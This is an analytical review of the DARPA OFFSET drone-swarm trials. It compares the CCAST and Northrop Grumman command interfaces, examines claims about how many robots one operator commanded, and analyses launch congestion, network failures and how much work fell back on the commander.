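A conventional command post shows units as symbols on a flat overhead map. Adams and colleagues argue that such a map could not support OFFSET's missions. Many of the printed codes hung on walls, which appear only as lines from above. Two drones occupy the same spot on the map if one is directly above the other, and so do two rooms on different floors. I3's "x-ray" mode cut away the part of a building that the commander pointed at. At FX-6 it could reveal a floor plan showing where robots and discoveries were inside the building.

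The commander had no other view of the town. At FX-6 they worked in a second-floor room of a cinder-block building, where they could hear the drones take off but not see them, and could not hear the ground robots at all.

These are good arguments against a flat map but weaker ones for a headset. RISE displayed a 3D model of the same town on a laptop, and its operator could fly the viewpoint down to street level to inspect a wall. A headset adds a sense of depth and lets the operator look around a corner by moving their head and place points directly in space by hand.

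Exact placement did matter for some hazards, which a commander could neutralize only by placing a waypoint within about two feet of where they seemed to be. But more accurate pointing would not have helped much, because GPS errors could put the robot's reported position off by as much as five metres, about eight times that distance.

### What the headset cost

To reduce the risk of motion sickness, I3 made no large change of view unless the commander caused it. This limited the use of saved viewpoints, which the designers had hoped would let the commander move quickly between districts. A smooth glide to a saved view could make the wearer uneasy, while an instant jump could disorient them and slow them down. Adams and colleagues report that many people with little or no training used I3 with simulated robots without ill effects, but do not say how long those people wore it. A demonstration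 probably causes much less nausea than a shift of three and a half hours.

The solid model also hid robots behind buildings, a drawback Adams and colleagues accepted in exchange for a better sense of where things were. The headset limited the view further because its resolution and field of view fell well short of the human eye's. The closer the commander leaned in to deal with one robot, the less of the town remained in sight. This happened most in the later stages of a mission, when more robots needed individual attention.

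Other problems came from using gaming equipment outdoors or in unheated buildings. At FX-3 the team found that the hand controllers worked badly in the cold. The command room at FX-6 was often many degrees colder than the air outside, so the commanders kept the controllers inside their clothing or used hand warmers. At two of the trials, the team ran the swarm from an open pavilion, where gusts of wind shook the tracking beacons.

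The Valve Index also had no eye tracker, and the commander could not wear the researchers' own tracker with it. Adams and colleagues therefore could not measure visual workload directly, although they expected vision to be one of the main demands of the job.

A headset also cuts its wearer off from the room. Both commanders said talking to colleagues added to their workload. One described having to switch context to understand a request before "re-submerging into I3".

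### Drawing orders in RISE

Northrop Grumman's operator gave orders by drawing on a display of the town. *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes symbols that each trigger a tactic. An S over a building orders a scan of its walls, a circle orders an overhead scan of an area, and a downward arrow orders a landing. The software matches the stroke to a known symbol and replaces the drawing with an icon.

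The icon's position determines the tactic's target. A building scan, for example, applies to the building nearest the icon. The operator can drag the icon elsewhere, click it to change settings such as the number of robots, or scribble over it to cancel the tactic. The icon is black while the tactic waits, blue while it runs, then green if it succeeds or red if it fails.

The operator draws the rest of the plan as lines. The operator first draws a symbol for the type of line and then the line itself, which is open for a route and closed for a no-go zone or an area to explore. If a no-go zone cuts across a road by mistake, the operator can pull its edge back with another stroke. Drawing a line from one icon to another chains the two tactics. To select particular robots, the operator draws a loop around them, which is RISE's form of explicit selection. This is probably much quicker than picking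 robots one at a time, at least when the right ones are parked together.

The map also showed how recently the swarm had observed each place. Places no robot had seen were dark brown, and places in current view appeared in full colour. Once the robots moved on, the colours faded to magenta over twenty minutes. During a joint run with CCAST at FX-6, the RISE commander used this display to find gaps in coverage and change the plan.

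Drawing saves screen space, and a developer can add a tactic without rearranging any menus, but the operator has to remember the symbols and draw them in a way that the software recognizes. In earlier tests, the recognition program, Jackknife, correctly identified 95% of flat drawings after seeing only two examples of each symbol, even when other people had drawn the examples. CCAST's commanders issued an average of 147 tactics per shift at FX-6, so a 5% error rate would mean about seven misread drawings a shift if they drew every tactic.

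Guests had more trouble than the main operator, whose own drawings had trained the software. About 15 people tried the team's interfaces at FX-4 and about 30 at FX-6, and they often asked for a button instead of a symbol. One guest said, "I struggled to remember all of the sketches." Williamson and colleagues answer that so many commands would need either a distracting number of buttons or a complicated menu. They add that in real use each operator would train the software on their own drawings beforehand. The team did not try this in the field, but it would probably help the software recognize sketches more than it would help operators remember them.

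### RISE on other devices

The same software ran on Windows, Linux and Android, on the HTC Vive virtual-reality headset, and on Microsoft's HoloLens 2, an augmented-reality headset that adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the real world. According to Taranta and colleagues, however, the FX-6 operator used a gaming laptop and a mouse on a rooftop at the south end of the town. The team had also replaced its early 3D models of the robots with flat icons, because the models' only clear advantage was that they looked better.

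A second person in the field wore the HoloLens. At FX-4 a cable connected the headset to the network, and the wearer could only watch. At FX-6 the wearer carried a radio and could walk through the town and give orders. Markers showed where drones were even when a building hid them. To order a scan, the wearer drew an S in the air towards a building, or selected the building by pinching their fingers and spoke the name of the tactic. A virtual map floated at the wearer's left hand, and a no-go zone drawn on it also appeared on the laptop operator's map.

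Users liked seeing information at the place it referred to, but bright sun made some icons hard to see, and people who gestured as they talked could set off commands by accident. An order drawn towards empty space took effect where the wearer was standing, which led one user to complain, "Now there's a tactic at my feet." The team tested only orders aimed at buildings. The headset therefore looks most useful to someone working close to the robots who can see and fix a local problem, which is a different job from running the whole swarm.

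### Why the commanders did not use speech more

Speech was a large part of the first I3 design. The commander would name the robots, then the tactic, then the target, using the radio alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie) for groups and areas. Speech recognition kept failing in the field, so SIFT abandoned it. Walker and colleagues blame an ageing recognition engine, microphones of mixed quality and noisy surroundings. The menus kept the fixed word order, which gave commanders a short checklist of what each tactic needed.

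Speech recognition has improved much since then, and the Pentagon's 2026 prize challenge for commanding groups of drones by speech, text or touch depends on that progress. But better recognition does not reduce the noise around the commander. Adams and colleagues had a faulty noise meter at FX-6, but its usable readings averaged about 61 decibels, the level of normal conversation, and reached 82. The commander also spent much of the shift talking to other people. Spoken orders would have to compete with those conversations, and the software would have to distinguish an order from a remark to a colleague.

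The HoloLens wearer could combine speech with pointing. Pinching identified the building, so the wearer did not have to describe which of about forty-five buildings they meant, and the software had to recognize only a short list of tactic names.

### Whether immersion helped

No controlled comparison shows that I3's virtual reality lowered the commander's workload or improved mission results. OFFSET did not include a test in which the same people ran the same missions with a headset and with an ordinary screen.

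Walker and colleagues compare I3 only with its own earlier versions. Commanders issued 147 tactics per shift at FX-6, up from 33 at FX-4, and kept significantly more robots at work. They wore a headset at both trials, so the headset cannot explain the change. Walker and colleagues mainly credit better controls for the mission plan and the context menu, both of which a laptop could offer. CCAST also had 183 robots at FX-6, compared with at most 110 at FX-4, and a longer event to practise in. More orders are not clearly a good sign either, since a commander may issue them because a well-functioning swarm creates more to do or because they have to keep repairing failures.

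Comparing the two teams does not settle the question either. RISE's operator had 174 robots under command from a laptop, so a person does not need a headset to launch a very large swarm. But a separate commander decided what RISE's operator should do next, while CCAST's commander issued every order from inside the headset. Williamson and colleagues conclude that the sketch interface presented information with "minimal cognitive load". Their evidence is the operators' experience and guests' comments, which the operators themselves wrote down. They did not measure workload, and Taranta and colleagues left a full user study for later.

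Research outside OFFSET offers some support for virtual reality. *Using virtual reality to control swarms of autonomous agents* (2018), which grew out of a DARPA-sponsored contest between military academies, argues that virtual reality improves a commander's situational awareness. Walker and colleagues also cite 2018 work by Haring and colleagues in which people controlled a swarm-like system in virtual reality with a manageable workload, although only in a game-like simulation.

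*Application of Virtual Reality in Human-Swarm Interaction* (2023) comes closer to the missing test. Its participants used both a desktop and a virtual-reality interface to interact with an autonomous drone swarm, and the study drew on their assessments of the two. CCAST could have run a similar comparison without flying anything, because its commanders handled simulated robots the same way as real ones. On November 11, 2021, when rain stopped work at Fort Campbell, they ran five shifts in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots. If I3 had also had a version for an ordinary screen, they could have alternated between that and the virtual-reality version.

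## How many robots and how many people stood behind "one commander"

Adams and colleagues conclude from FX-6 that a single human can deploy a swarm of 100 mixed robots, and Taranta and colleagues conclude that a single operator controlled 174. Shortly before the trial, Roque reported for the defence publisher Janes, in *DARPA hosting final drone swarm demo in November*, that DARPA wanted one operator to control over 200 robots, twice the number it had asked for in 2020.

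The number of robots in such a ratio depends heavily on which ones are counted: those the team owns, those placed in the launch area, those given a task, or those that leave. Each group may be smaller than the one before it, and the robots that leave are not all out at the same time. Some of CCAST's robots also existed only in software.

### From 183 robots to 74

CCAST had 139 aircraft and 44 ground robots at FX-6, for a total of 183. The team had planned to bring at least 250 robots, and Brown and Adams attributed the shortfall to "uncontrollable circumstances".

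On 16 November, the day official visitors came, the team aimed to place every working robot in the launch area and send them all out at once. It placed 81 aircraft and 10 ground robots, half the fleet. In the first 35 minutes, 74 of these 91 robots went out, many of them more than once.

Fewer robots were active at once for much of that time. Most of the aircraft were back within 15 minutes because they had finished their task, run low on battery or met a hazard that neutralized them. They then had to wait for the medic or for fresh batteries. Adams and colleagues show the number active at once only as a curve, which drops steeply after the first launch. That number cannot have exceeded 74 in those 35 minutes.

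Physical robots sometimes received an order and failed to carry it out, so the researchers logged "tasked" and "active" robots separately. Just before the visitors left, the commander issued a single tactic meant for nearly sixty robots. This is good evidence of how many robots one order could cover, but not of how many carried it out.

After the visitors had gone, the team added 30 virtual vehicles, and the number of different vehicles sent out reached 103. At least 73 of those must have been physical. The total of 103 is the closest figure to the "100 heterogeneous robots" in the study's conclusion, but it supports only the narrower claim that one commander sent out about 100 vehicles during a two-hour shift, up to three in ten of them simulated.

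Virtual vehicles can reasonably be counted when measuring how many robots one person can give orders to, but they caused fewer problems after receiving them. A simulated drone carried out its tactic automatically and never got stuck behind another drone, and nobody had to walk out and change its battery. On 17 November, one commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks at the same time. The plan for that shift called for 118 physical robots, but network faults kept nearly all of them on the ground, and the team later restarted with 81.

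CCAST's largest deployment came on 18 November, in one of the shifts that the two teams ran side by side. The team placed 140 physical robots, later added 50 virtual ones, and sent out 110 different vehicles from this pool of 190. Adams and colleagues do not say how many of the 110 were physical, but at least 60 must have been, since only 50 virtual vehicles were available. Two commanders, each with a headset, shared the work in this shift, one taking the west of the team's area and the other the east. They disagreed about whether sharing the job reduced or increased the workload. Each commander had an average of 55 vehicles, so the 110 is not evidence of how many one person can command. The number of robots working at once cannot be determined from the log, because a fault made the recorded number of tasked vehicles rise with each new order and never fall.

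### Northrop Grumman's 174

RISE's figure is stronger because it refers to physical robots in use at the same time. The team brought 274 machines to Fort Campbell: 158 multirotor aircraft, 97 ground robots and 19 fixed-wing aircraft. Taranta and colleagues report that the team used more of them each shift and, by the end of the event, was using 174 at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

They do not name the shift, but it was probably one of the joint ones on 18 November. The briefing for that afternoon, which Adams and colleagues reproduce, gives the other team 90 multirotors, 90 ground robots and one fixed-wing aircraft. If that was the run, RISE used every ground robot it had placed and all but seven of its aircraft. Together the two teams had 321 physical robots in the town that afternoon. These were two swarms with separate commanders who did not talk to each other, although DARPA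 wanted the largest swarm ever deployed.

| What the number counts | Number | Who gave the orders |
|---|---|---|
| CCAST fleet | 183 physical | – |
| CCAST, placed on 16 November | 91 physical | One commander |
| CCAST, sent out in the first 35 minutes | 74 physical | One commander |
| CCAST, sent out during the whole shift | 103, up to 30 of them virtual | One commander |
| CCAST, placed on 18 November | 140 physical | Two commanders |
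| CCAST, sent out during that shift | 110, up to 50 of them virtual | Two commanders |
| RISE fleet | 274 physical | – |
| RISE, in use simultaneously | 174 physical | One operator, directed by a commander |

The weak point in the RISE claim is the word "simultaneously", which Taranta and colleagues do not define. They also publish no count of active robots over time for the 174-robot run. The 84 aircraft might all have been flying at once, or some might have been on the ground waiting for a battery. Ground robots might also have stood idle after reaching their assigned zones. The team acknowledges that hardware errors and missing automation sometimes left robots idle because the operator had no useful order to give them.

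RISE also took part mainly in phase 0, the scouting phase, because its ground robots could not steer precisely enough to enter buildings. The figure of 174 therefore supports the claim that one operator can deploy and direct a very large scouting force, but it provides little evidence about a raid, in which robots have to act together at a doorway and the operator may have to deal with a few of them at a time.

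A smaller run, with 100 robots, better shows what such a force could achieve. RISE detected about 600 artifacts in roughly the first 20 minutes, nearly a third of the 1,901 tags in the town. This count comes from the Navy center's software, not the team's own logs.

Neither team reached 200 robots under one operator, and DARPA had planned for 250. Taranta and colleagues blame logistics, which at FX-6 depended largely on people, rather than technology. They argue that their system could handle 250 robots on its network, but the team never got that many into use at an official trial.

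### The people behind the operator

Northrop Grumman filled four main roles at FX-6 with one person each:

- The swarm commander set the objectives, made the plan and changed it as the mission went on. The commander watched the same map as the operator.
- The swarm operator turned the plan into tactics, reported what the robots found and suggested what to do next.
- The swarm health engineer monitored the radio network and the condition of each robot, and tried to fix faults remotely.
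- The field operations officer handled the placing, recovery and repair of robots, and was responsible for safety.

Eight or nine support staff worked under the field officer, and an engineer from Rajant, which supplied the radios, helped with the network. That makes 13 or 14 people.

The operator could ask the health engineer to command individual robots or find out why one was not responding. These jobs take the most time per robot, and handing them to a colleague helped the operator keep commanding the swarm as a whole. All three members of the command team sat on the same roof with similar laptops, so passing on a problem must have been easy.

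The ratio changes a good deal as more of these people enter it:

| People included | Number of people | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1 | 174 |
| Operator and commander | 2 | 87 |
| Operator, commander and health engineer | 3 | 58 |
| Everyone on the RISE team | 13–14 | 12–13 |

The last figure is barely higher than the eight to twelve robots that earlier research had found one operator could handle, but the two aren't comparable because those studies counted only operators. The "one soldier per robot" baseline that both teams wanted to improve on also leaves out whoever charges and repairs the robot, so 174 to one is the right figure to compare with it when measuring the operator's reach. The figure of 12 or 13 robots per person is more useful to an army deciding how many soldiers to send. A team of 13 or 14 is also larger than a nine-soldier US Army rifle squad, and OFFSET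 was supposed to serve small infantry units.

The division of roles is evidence about workload. Taranta and colleagues write that the team settled on it over five large field experiments, and that each role matched the responsibility one person could handle without overload. The team had built its system around a single operator, but found it better to have someone else decide what the operator should do.

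#### CCAST's helpers

Adams and colleagues give no headcount for the CCAST team, so the same sum is impossible, but they describe many of the helpers. One team member set up the dispatcher in another part of the site, too far away to speak to the commander directly, and checked its link to the mobile-network base station. The helpers also included safety spotters in the field, people who looked after the robots and changed batteries, and the walking medic. The two commanders took turns, and the one off shift often helped lay out the robots.

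The CCAST commander also took instructions from a teammate. Adams and colleagues mention a team member responsible for choosing the mission plan and tactics, who might ask for a survey of a particular building in the northwest corner. Elsewhere they describe a commander taking instructions from the team leader, who may well have been that team member. The commander was still the only one who entered orders, and devised many of them alone, especially when robots got stuck. But the job was closer to that of RISE's operator than the shared title of "swarm commander" suggests.

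Even the researcher measuring the commander's workload took part in the operation. The team communicated by walkie-talkie, and this researcher relayed messages that needed the commander's answer. The researcher also relayed the commander's announcements to the team, such as a warning that aircraft were about to launch, so the commander did not have to follow all the radio traffic while wearing the headset.

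### Would the ground crew disappear?

Taranta and colleagues call the field officer's role an "artifact" of how the trials worked, the robots' short battery life and the safety rules for testing so many machines. They expect the need for support staff to "subside" as the technology matures.

Spotters were there because people were walking beneath experimental aircraft, and a combat unit would probably not post them around an enemy-held town. CCAST had a walking medic only because of the game's rules. Changing batteries was real work, but it resulted from the choice of cheap aircraft. At 10 to 20 minutes a flight, keeping all 81 in the air on 16 November would have taken between four and eight battery changes a minute. The crew instead changed batteries in batches, about 15 minutes into the shift, at about 10:50 and once more later.

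This labour grows in direct proportion to the fleet, unlike the work of giving an order. Better software for the commander does not reduce it, so the ground crew's share of the team grows with the swarm unless machines take over the crew's work.

At FX-6, Sentien Robotics' automatic drone trailer, controlled by RISE, did take over some of this work. But it had only two launch pads, and Taranta and colleagues judge it better suited to keeping a few drones in the air continuously than to launching many at once. Even if each pad could launch a drone every minute, 84 drones would need 42 minutes to take off, and the first would run out of power long before the last one left. A mass launch would require many such trailers and people to drive and maintain them.

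The reply also leaves out repairs. Sensors and motors broke during the trials, and supposedly identical robots behaved differently. The team could send new software to 50 robots in 5 to 15 minutes, but updating and calibrating their flight controllers remained laborious to the end of the program. Longer-lasting batteries would not remove this work, and relaxed safety rules might add to it if they led to more crashes. The field crew could probably shrink a great deal but not disappear. Even if it did, RISE would still have its commander, operator and health engineer, or one person for every 58 robots.

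### Crews in Ukraine

Five years later, the war in Ukraine offers a harder test, because Ukraine's army is short of people and has good reason to cut crews. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe drone swarms as already in use there and urge NATO to follow quickly. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls the term "swarm" one of the most overused in the war, routinely applied to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. The number of drones in an attack doesn't show how many one person can command. Entertainment companies launch thousands at a time for light shows, as Brown and Adams note, but these mostly follow preprogrammed flight paths.

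Where reports from Ukraine give a ratio, it is far below OFFSET's. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that a Ukrainian unit called Lasar's Group assigns a raid of five bomber drones to a single pilot to save manpower. This requires fewer pilots than assigning one to each drone, but the bombers also need people to arm and launch them.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for carrying cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes of the mission.

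The cargo operator starts by giving one order to the whole group, as an OFFSET commander does, but has to fly each drone by hand at the end, like an ordinary drone pilot. If each final approach took three minutes, five drones would need fifteen minutes of hands-on flying and would have to arrive at intervals, which staggered take-offs would help to arrange. The final approaches would then limit the size of the group, however good the automation was earlier in the flight.

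The ministry says the technology helped one battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, double its cargo deliveries within a month. It does not say how many drones fly in a group or how many people prepare them, so it is unclear whether deliveries per soldier also doubled. People still had to load twice as much cargo. The Ukrainian reports support the OFFSET teams' belief that one person can do the work of several pilots, but they do not yet support the prediction that the ground crew will shrink too.

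## Where the swarm failed and work returned to the commander

A commander could send out sixty drones with one order only if the drones found their own way, stayed in contact and were the right ones to send. When any of this failed, the commander had to find the drones in trouble, work out what was wrong with each one and give it a separate order. The work then grew with the number of drones in trouble, which is the O(*n*) effort that group tactics are meant to avoid.

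### Congestion in the launch zone

CCAST's problems often started before a drone left the launch zone. At FX-6 the zone was a 142-metre stretch of road, six metres wide, and two smaller strips, totalling 1,468 square metres. Power lines close to the road limited where drones could take off. The drones avoided one another mainly by sharing their GPS positions, because their cheap sensors and computers could not detect and dodge another aircraft fast enough. GPS errors of up to five metres could make two drones parked two metres apart appear to be in the same spot, and the planning software might then find no clear path for either.

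This was the reason for CCAST's five-metre spacing. A five-metre grid would hold about a hundred robots, based on the dimensions Brown and Adams give. The 91 robots the team placed on 16 November would just fit, but the 140 it placed two days later must have stood closer together or taken up more ground.

The team had planned for 240 robots, but its software required at least two metres between two aircraft, four between an aircraft and a ground robot, and six between two ground robots. At these distances, only 130 robots fitted into the planned launch zone at Leschi Town, the mock town at Joint Base Lewis-McChord. The zone first planned at Fort Campbell had room for 206. Most of the minimums were smaller than the possible GPS error, and earlier trials had shown that the team often needed twice the minimum distance to avoid congestion.

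A drone counted as blocked when it could not plan a path or a moving object got in its way. It hovered and tried again, resetting its planner every ten seconds and restarting the whole planning process after thirty. Hovering uses more power than flying forward, so a badly blocked drone could use up its battery without inspecting anything.

#### Simulated launches

Brown and Adams ran 1,600 simulated launches of sixty drones to see how far a better layout and better timing could reduce congestion. Half the runs used a model of Leschi Town, where DARPA had first planned to hold the trial, and half used a model of the town at Fort Campbell. The researchers varied the number of waves, up to six, and the distance between drones, from two to five metres. They also tried two sets of buildings at Leschi Town, and compared a square grid of drones with a staggered, hexagonal one at Fort Campbell. They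 ran every combination 20 times.

In both towns, most blocks happened in or near the launch zone, soon after a wave took off. Wider spacing reduced the total time drones spent blocked, although increasing it from four metres to five usually made little further difference.

Brown and Adams consider total blocked time a better measure than the number of blocks, because a drone stuck above the car park for ten minutes counts as one block, while one that gets away may be blocked again at the next building. At Fort Campbell, drones two metres apart had the fewest blocks but spent significantly longer blocked than drones four or five metres apart.

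Launching in waves helped up to a point. For one set of buildings at Leschi Town, drones spent the least time blocked with two waves, and more waves increased that time. For the other set, the time fell with up to three waves and then levelled off. At Fort Campbell, three waves did significantly better than one or six. With six waves, the last drones take off seven and a half minutes after the first, when some of the early ones may already be returning. The best number depended on the buildings in the plan, so the team had to simulate each plan to find it, which a commander improvising a launch mid-shift could not do.

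The staggered layout was a failure. It saved about 13% of the space between rows, but drones spent significantly more time blocked.

Blocks were also much more common at Fort Campbell than at Leschi Town. Brown and Adams attribute this partly to a smaller launch zone, which they put at 520 square metres, 40% of the size of Leschi Town's. But elsewhere they give its size as 1,517 square metres, which is larger than Leschi Town's, and sixty drones spaced five metres apart would not have fitted into 520. The arrangement of the drones may explain more of the difference. At Leschi Town they stood in two long rows on a road, whereas at Fort Campbell they stood in six rows, where many had neighbours on every side. Much of the Fort Campbell traffic also passed through a choke point just north of the zone on its way to the buildings the drones had to survey.

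#### What happened in the field

After FX-6, Brown and Adams tested the simulator against the shift of 16 November. They chose it because the network had worked throughout and the plan had sent up as many drones as possible at the start. They ran that shift's plan 20 times in simulation and compared the results with the first hour of the real log.

| Blocks | Real shift | Simulation (average) |
|---|---|---|
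| New blocks at the start | 31 | 38 |
| Lasting up to half a minute | 195 | 203 |
| Lasting between half a minute and a minute | 46 | 17 |

Very few blocks lasted longer than a minute in either case. The timing of the blocks matched well, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for their lengths was 0.996.

That second figure overstates the simulator's accuracy. Short blocks greatly outnumbered long ones in both cases, which is enough to produce a very high correlation. The real shift had nearly three times as many blocks lasting between half a minute and a minute as the simulation did, even though the commander was trying to free the drones. These longer blocks are the most likely to need a person's help. The simulator is a good guide to when congestion will begin, but it probably underestimates how much of it the commander will have to handle.

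The simulation also left out the enemy and the commander's orders. Simulated drones blocked one another around a heavily defended building in one corner of the town. The real shift had no blocks there because the defences neutralized the drones before they could queue.

#### Nudge, stop, return

The commander could try to free a blocked drone with a "nudge", which moved it by a set amount, usually upwards, so that it could look for a path from a slightly different place. If that failed, the commander could stop the drone's tactic and either give it a new one or order it back to the launch zone.

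Each remedy was quick, but the commander had to know which drones needed it. The log has about four blocks a minute over the hour, and four in five lasted less than thirty seconds, which suggests that the drones resolved most of them without help. Commanders therefore usually waited before intervening, but on 16 November, with visitors watching, the commander intervened early to get the swarm out over the town. Many of the manual orders in the first quarter of an hour were nudges, stops and new tasks for drones whose tactics the commander had stopped.

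Some of the congestion came from the commander's own orders. After the crew changed the batteries, the commander began sending out larger groups, and the number of blocks rose again. Across the hour, minutes with more orders tended to have more blocks (a modest correlation of 0.45). A commander who responds to a slow launch by ordering up more drones may therefore have to free more of them.

CCAST's own procedures made this worse. Each drone normally returned to the exact spot it had left, so returning drones met others that were taking off. The team could have used several landing areas, but it wanted the drones back where people could change their batteries and collect everything at the end of a shift. Brown and Adams suggest that the dispatcher hold each drone on the ground for a short, random time before take-off, a simpler remedy that nobody had tested. A drone waiting on the ground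 would use far less battery than one hovering above the car park.

### Losing contact with the robots

CCAST's robots communicated over LTE, the technology used in 4G mobile phones. Each robot had a modem and needed a clear line of sight to a base station. Trees and buildings often blocked the signal, and robots lost contact altogether when they went indoors. Each robot planned its own route, so it did not need constant instructions, but the commander could not give it a new task until it regained contact.

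The robots could not communicate directly with one another. Each drone sent its position through the base station to the dispatcher, which passed it on to the rest of the swarm. If either of two neighbouring drones lost its connection, they could no longer exchange positions. Taranta and colleagues point out that this increased the risk of a collision, a concern the CCAST team had raised itself.

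A fault in the base station affected the whole swarm. Every time the team restarted the network, it also had to restart the dispatcher and all the robots. This happened several times in the first hour and a half of a shift on 17 November. The following afternoon, two commanders sharing the swarm lost contact with it at about 14:35. The team restarted the robots in the launch zone at 14:42, then had to reset the network and restart the robots twice more by 15:05.

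Partial failures probably took more of the commander's attention, because someone had to work out which robots were affected. Earlier that afternoon, several drones had failed to take off when ordered, and the team spent about eight minutes trying to find out why. Near the end of the shift, one commander ordered five drones to attack a fortified artifact, but only one took off. Only several robots acting together could neutralize the artifact, so the commander had to get the other drones moving or abandon the attempt, whereas a search can still produce something useful with one drone.

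One commander told Adams and colleagues that position reports had at one point fallen at least half a minute behind. The team kept giving orders although it knew that neither I3 nor the dispatcher had accurate positions for the robots. "We were flying blind," the commander said. A drone flying at five metres per second covers 150 metres in half a minute, about half the width of the town. The delay could also have led the dispatcher to choose the wrong robot, since it used the same positions to find the nearest free one.

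The joint shifts added to the delays. I3 now also received position reports from Northrop Grumman's robots, and one commander found it slower to respond to the controls.

#### RISE's mesh network

Northrop Grumman had started with a similar design, using ordinary Wi-Fi and fixed access points. The team had to survey each site, find power for the access points and connect them before a mission could begin. Even then, the concrete buildings left large areas without a signal. The team concluded that troops could not do all this preparation before a real attack.

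It switched to a mesh network, in which every robot's radio can relay messages for the others. A robot behind a building can then stay in contact through another robot at the corner. Soar Technology's building-search software automatically placed some robots as relays so that maps made deep inside a building could reach the rest of the swarm.

With the new radios, all the robots shared the same frequencies. The standard messaging software needed many messages just to establish which devices were present. When many radios transmitted at once, they lost data and sent it again, which added more traffic until the network became practically unusable.

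The team solved this by writing its own messaging system. A robot could send one message to the whole group instead of a separate copy to each of more than 200 recipients. The software repeated an important message if a recipient reported it missing, but did not repeat less important ones. Between FX-3 and FX-6, this helped the team go from a network that failed beyond a few tens of robots to one that supported 174 at once.

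RISE's display also marked a robot's status as unknown if the robot had sent nothing for seven seconds. This warned the operator about silent robots, though it might not have caught CCAST's problem, in which reports kept arriving but were out of date. In a serious emergency, the operator could use a separate radio channel to make every aircraft land and shut down at once.

The mesh network was probably the better choice for a town full of concrete, because robots could route messages around obstacles and the failure of one ground radio did not cut off the whole swarm. But the evidence is uneven. Adams and colleagues give a minute-by-minute account of CCAST's network failures, while Taranta and colleagues describe their network's design in much more detail than its faults at FX-6. RISE also had a health engineer to handle network trouble and an engineer from the radio manufacturer on site,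 so some of its failures may have reached only the engineers, whereas CCAST's reached its commander directly.

### When the software could pick the wrong drone

CCAST's dispatcher normally chose robots for the commander, but it treated physical and simulated robots alike. This was useful for enlarging the swarm with virtual vehicles, but dangerous when people were working among the parked drones and only the virtual ones were supposed to move.

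In one of the first shifts that mixed real and simulated vehicles, a commander realized that the software would "happily dish out virtual and real platforms" for the same order. The commander then had to pick out only simulated drones from the crowded launch zone in I3, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew. The commander described feeling "red lined" by this kind of work.

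Adams and colleagues give the example of the 13 November shift, when some of the smaller contractors were testing their technology with the swarm. The briefing listed 66 physical aircraft and only 10 virtual ones, so a commander looking for a virtual drone had to search among more than six times as many real ones. I3 marked the virtual vehicles, but the commander still had to check them individually.

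The same thing happened on 18 November. After the network failures, the team added virtual vehicles so that the two commanders could carry on. Some physical robots were coming back into contact, and the commanders had to avoid giving them orders, which both said was stressful.

The prepared mission plans did not have this problem. On 16 November, for example, the plan assigned physical and virtual robots to separate tactics. The problem arose when the commander improvised an order and let the dispatcher choose the robots. A simple setting to exclude physical robots would have let the commander keep using automatic selection. I3 already let the commander give orders to a group with a shared label, so labeling the virtual robots might also have worked.

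This exact problem came from the way CCAST tested its swarm, since a combat unit would have no virtual drones to confuse with real ones. But a unit would still sometimes need to keep certain drones on the ground, such as when a soldier is changing their batteries. If the software does not account for such a restriction, the commander has to enforce it manually.

#### What explicit selection did to the job

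Tactics lost much of their benefit when the commander had to choose robots one by one. To survey twelve buildings, a commander using the mission plan might open a single signal. With automatic selection, the commander could order the surveys in 24 clicks, two per building. With explicit selection, the commander had to pick out sixty suitable drones individually.

The commander also had less attention left for the mission. One commander said that whenever they could not rely on automatic selection, they were "stuck in the mud" and unable to think about higher-level tasks. This was more likely when something else had already gone wrong, because faults in the network or the robots gave commanders reason to distrust the dispatcher. They therefore had to do the most detailed work when they most needed an overview of the swarm.

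### Doorways, waypoints and robots that would not fit

Position errors also caused trouble after the robots reached their targets. A ground robot might have to get close enough to an explosive device to disable it by radio, but not so close that the device neutralized it first. This was particularly hard with devices that several robots had to disable together.

The commander could try to solve this by placing waypoints by hand, but had to allow for errors in the reported positions of both the device and the robot, and for the safety margin that the software kept around obstacles. The route planner might also ignore a waypoint that was too close to another, keep the robot on the road, or send it around the whole town to reach somewhere nearby. One commander singled out "trying to push rovers into just the right position" as a source of extra work.

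At this point, the commander was almost driving the robots by remote control. They corrected one robot's position, waited to see where it ended up, and corrected it again. They had no order that would do the same for the next robot.

RISE had similar trouble at doorways. Its main ground robot, the R1, was just under half a metre long, so a doorway 90 centimetres wide left only about 20 centimetres on either side of a robot that size. GPS could be wrong by about five metres, so the R1 had to find the opening with its camera and a laser scanner, and work out its position from the scanner and how far its wheels had turned. The team had demonstrated an indoor search with its ground robots at FX-3, but at FX-6 the team's attempts to enter buildings or engage hostile fighters often failed because of errors in sensing and positioning.

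The RISE team responded by staying mainly in the scouting phase, where its robots could still do useful work. Taranta and colleagues attribute most failed tasks to robots that could not work out where they were or find their way. Other robots then had to take over the tasks, or the commander had to rethink the plan. The operator kept working with large groups by continuing to scout from the air, but the swarm made little progress with the raid. CCAST's commanders more often kept trying to get individual robots into position, so it is hard to compare the workload the two systems created.

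### How much better hardware would help

Taranta and colleagues argue that their operator's difficulties came mainly from hardware errors and missing automation, and do not reflect how a swarm would work in normal use. They expect that better robots and the tactics they were already developing will overcome these problems.

Better hardware would help. More accurate positioning would let a team park more drones in the same space and let ground robots approach a target with fewer corrections. Bigger batteries would reduce the number of drones returning to the launch zone while others are taking off. The best evidence of this is RISE's move to mesh radios, which removed the need to place access points around a town before the mission.

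But the new radios did not work with a large swarm until the team replaced the messaging software. Not everyone has chosen a mesh since then. *A Modular and Scalable System Architecture for Heterogeneous UAV Swarms* (2025), which describes a system for coordinating groups of drones, proposes moving to a private 5G network because ordinary wireless links may not cope in congested environments. A 5G network can carry much more data than CCAST's LTE, but a building can still block the signal between a drone and the base station.

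Congestion would not disappear either. Brown and Adams cite 2002 research by Lerman and Galstyan in which adding robots improved the group's performance at first but made each robot less effective, and beyond a certain size the whole group did worse. Accurate positions would raise that limit, but drones would still have to share the air above a small launch zone. The problem with virtual drones had even less to do with hardware, because the dispatcher needed a rule about which robots it could use.

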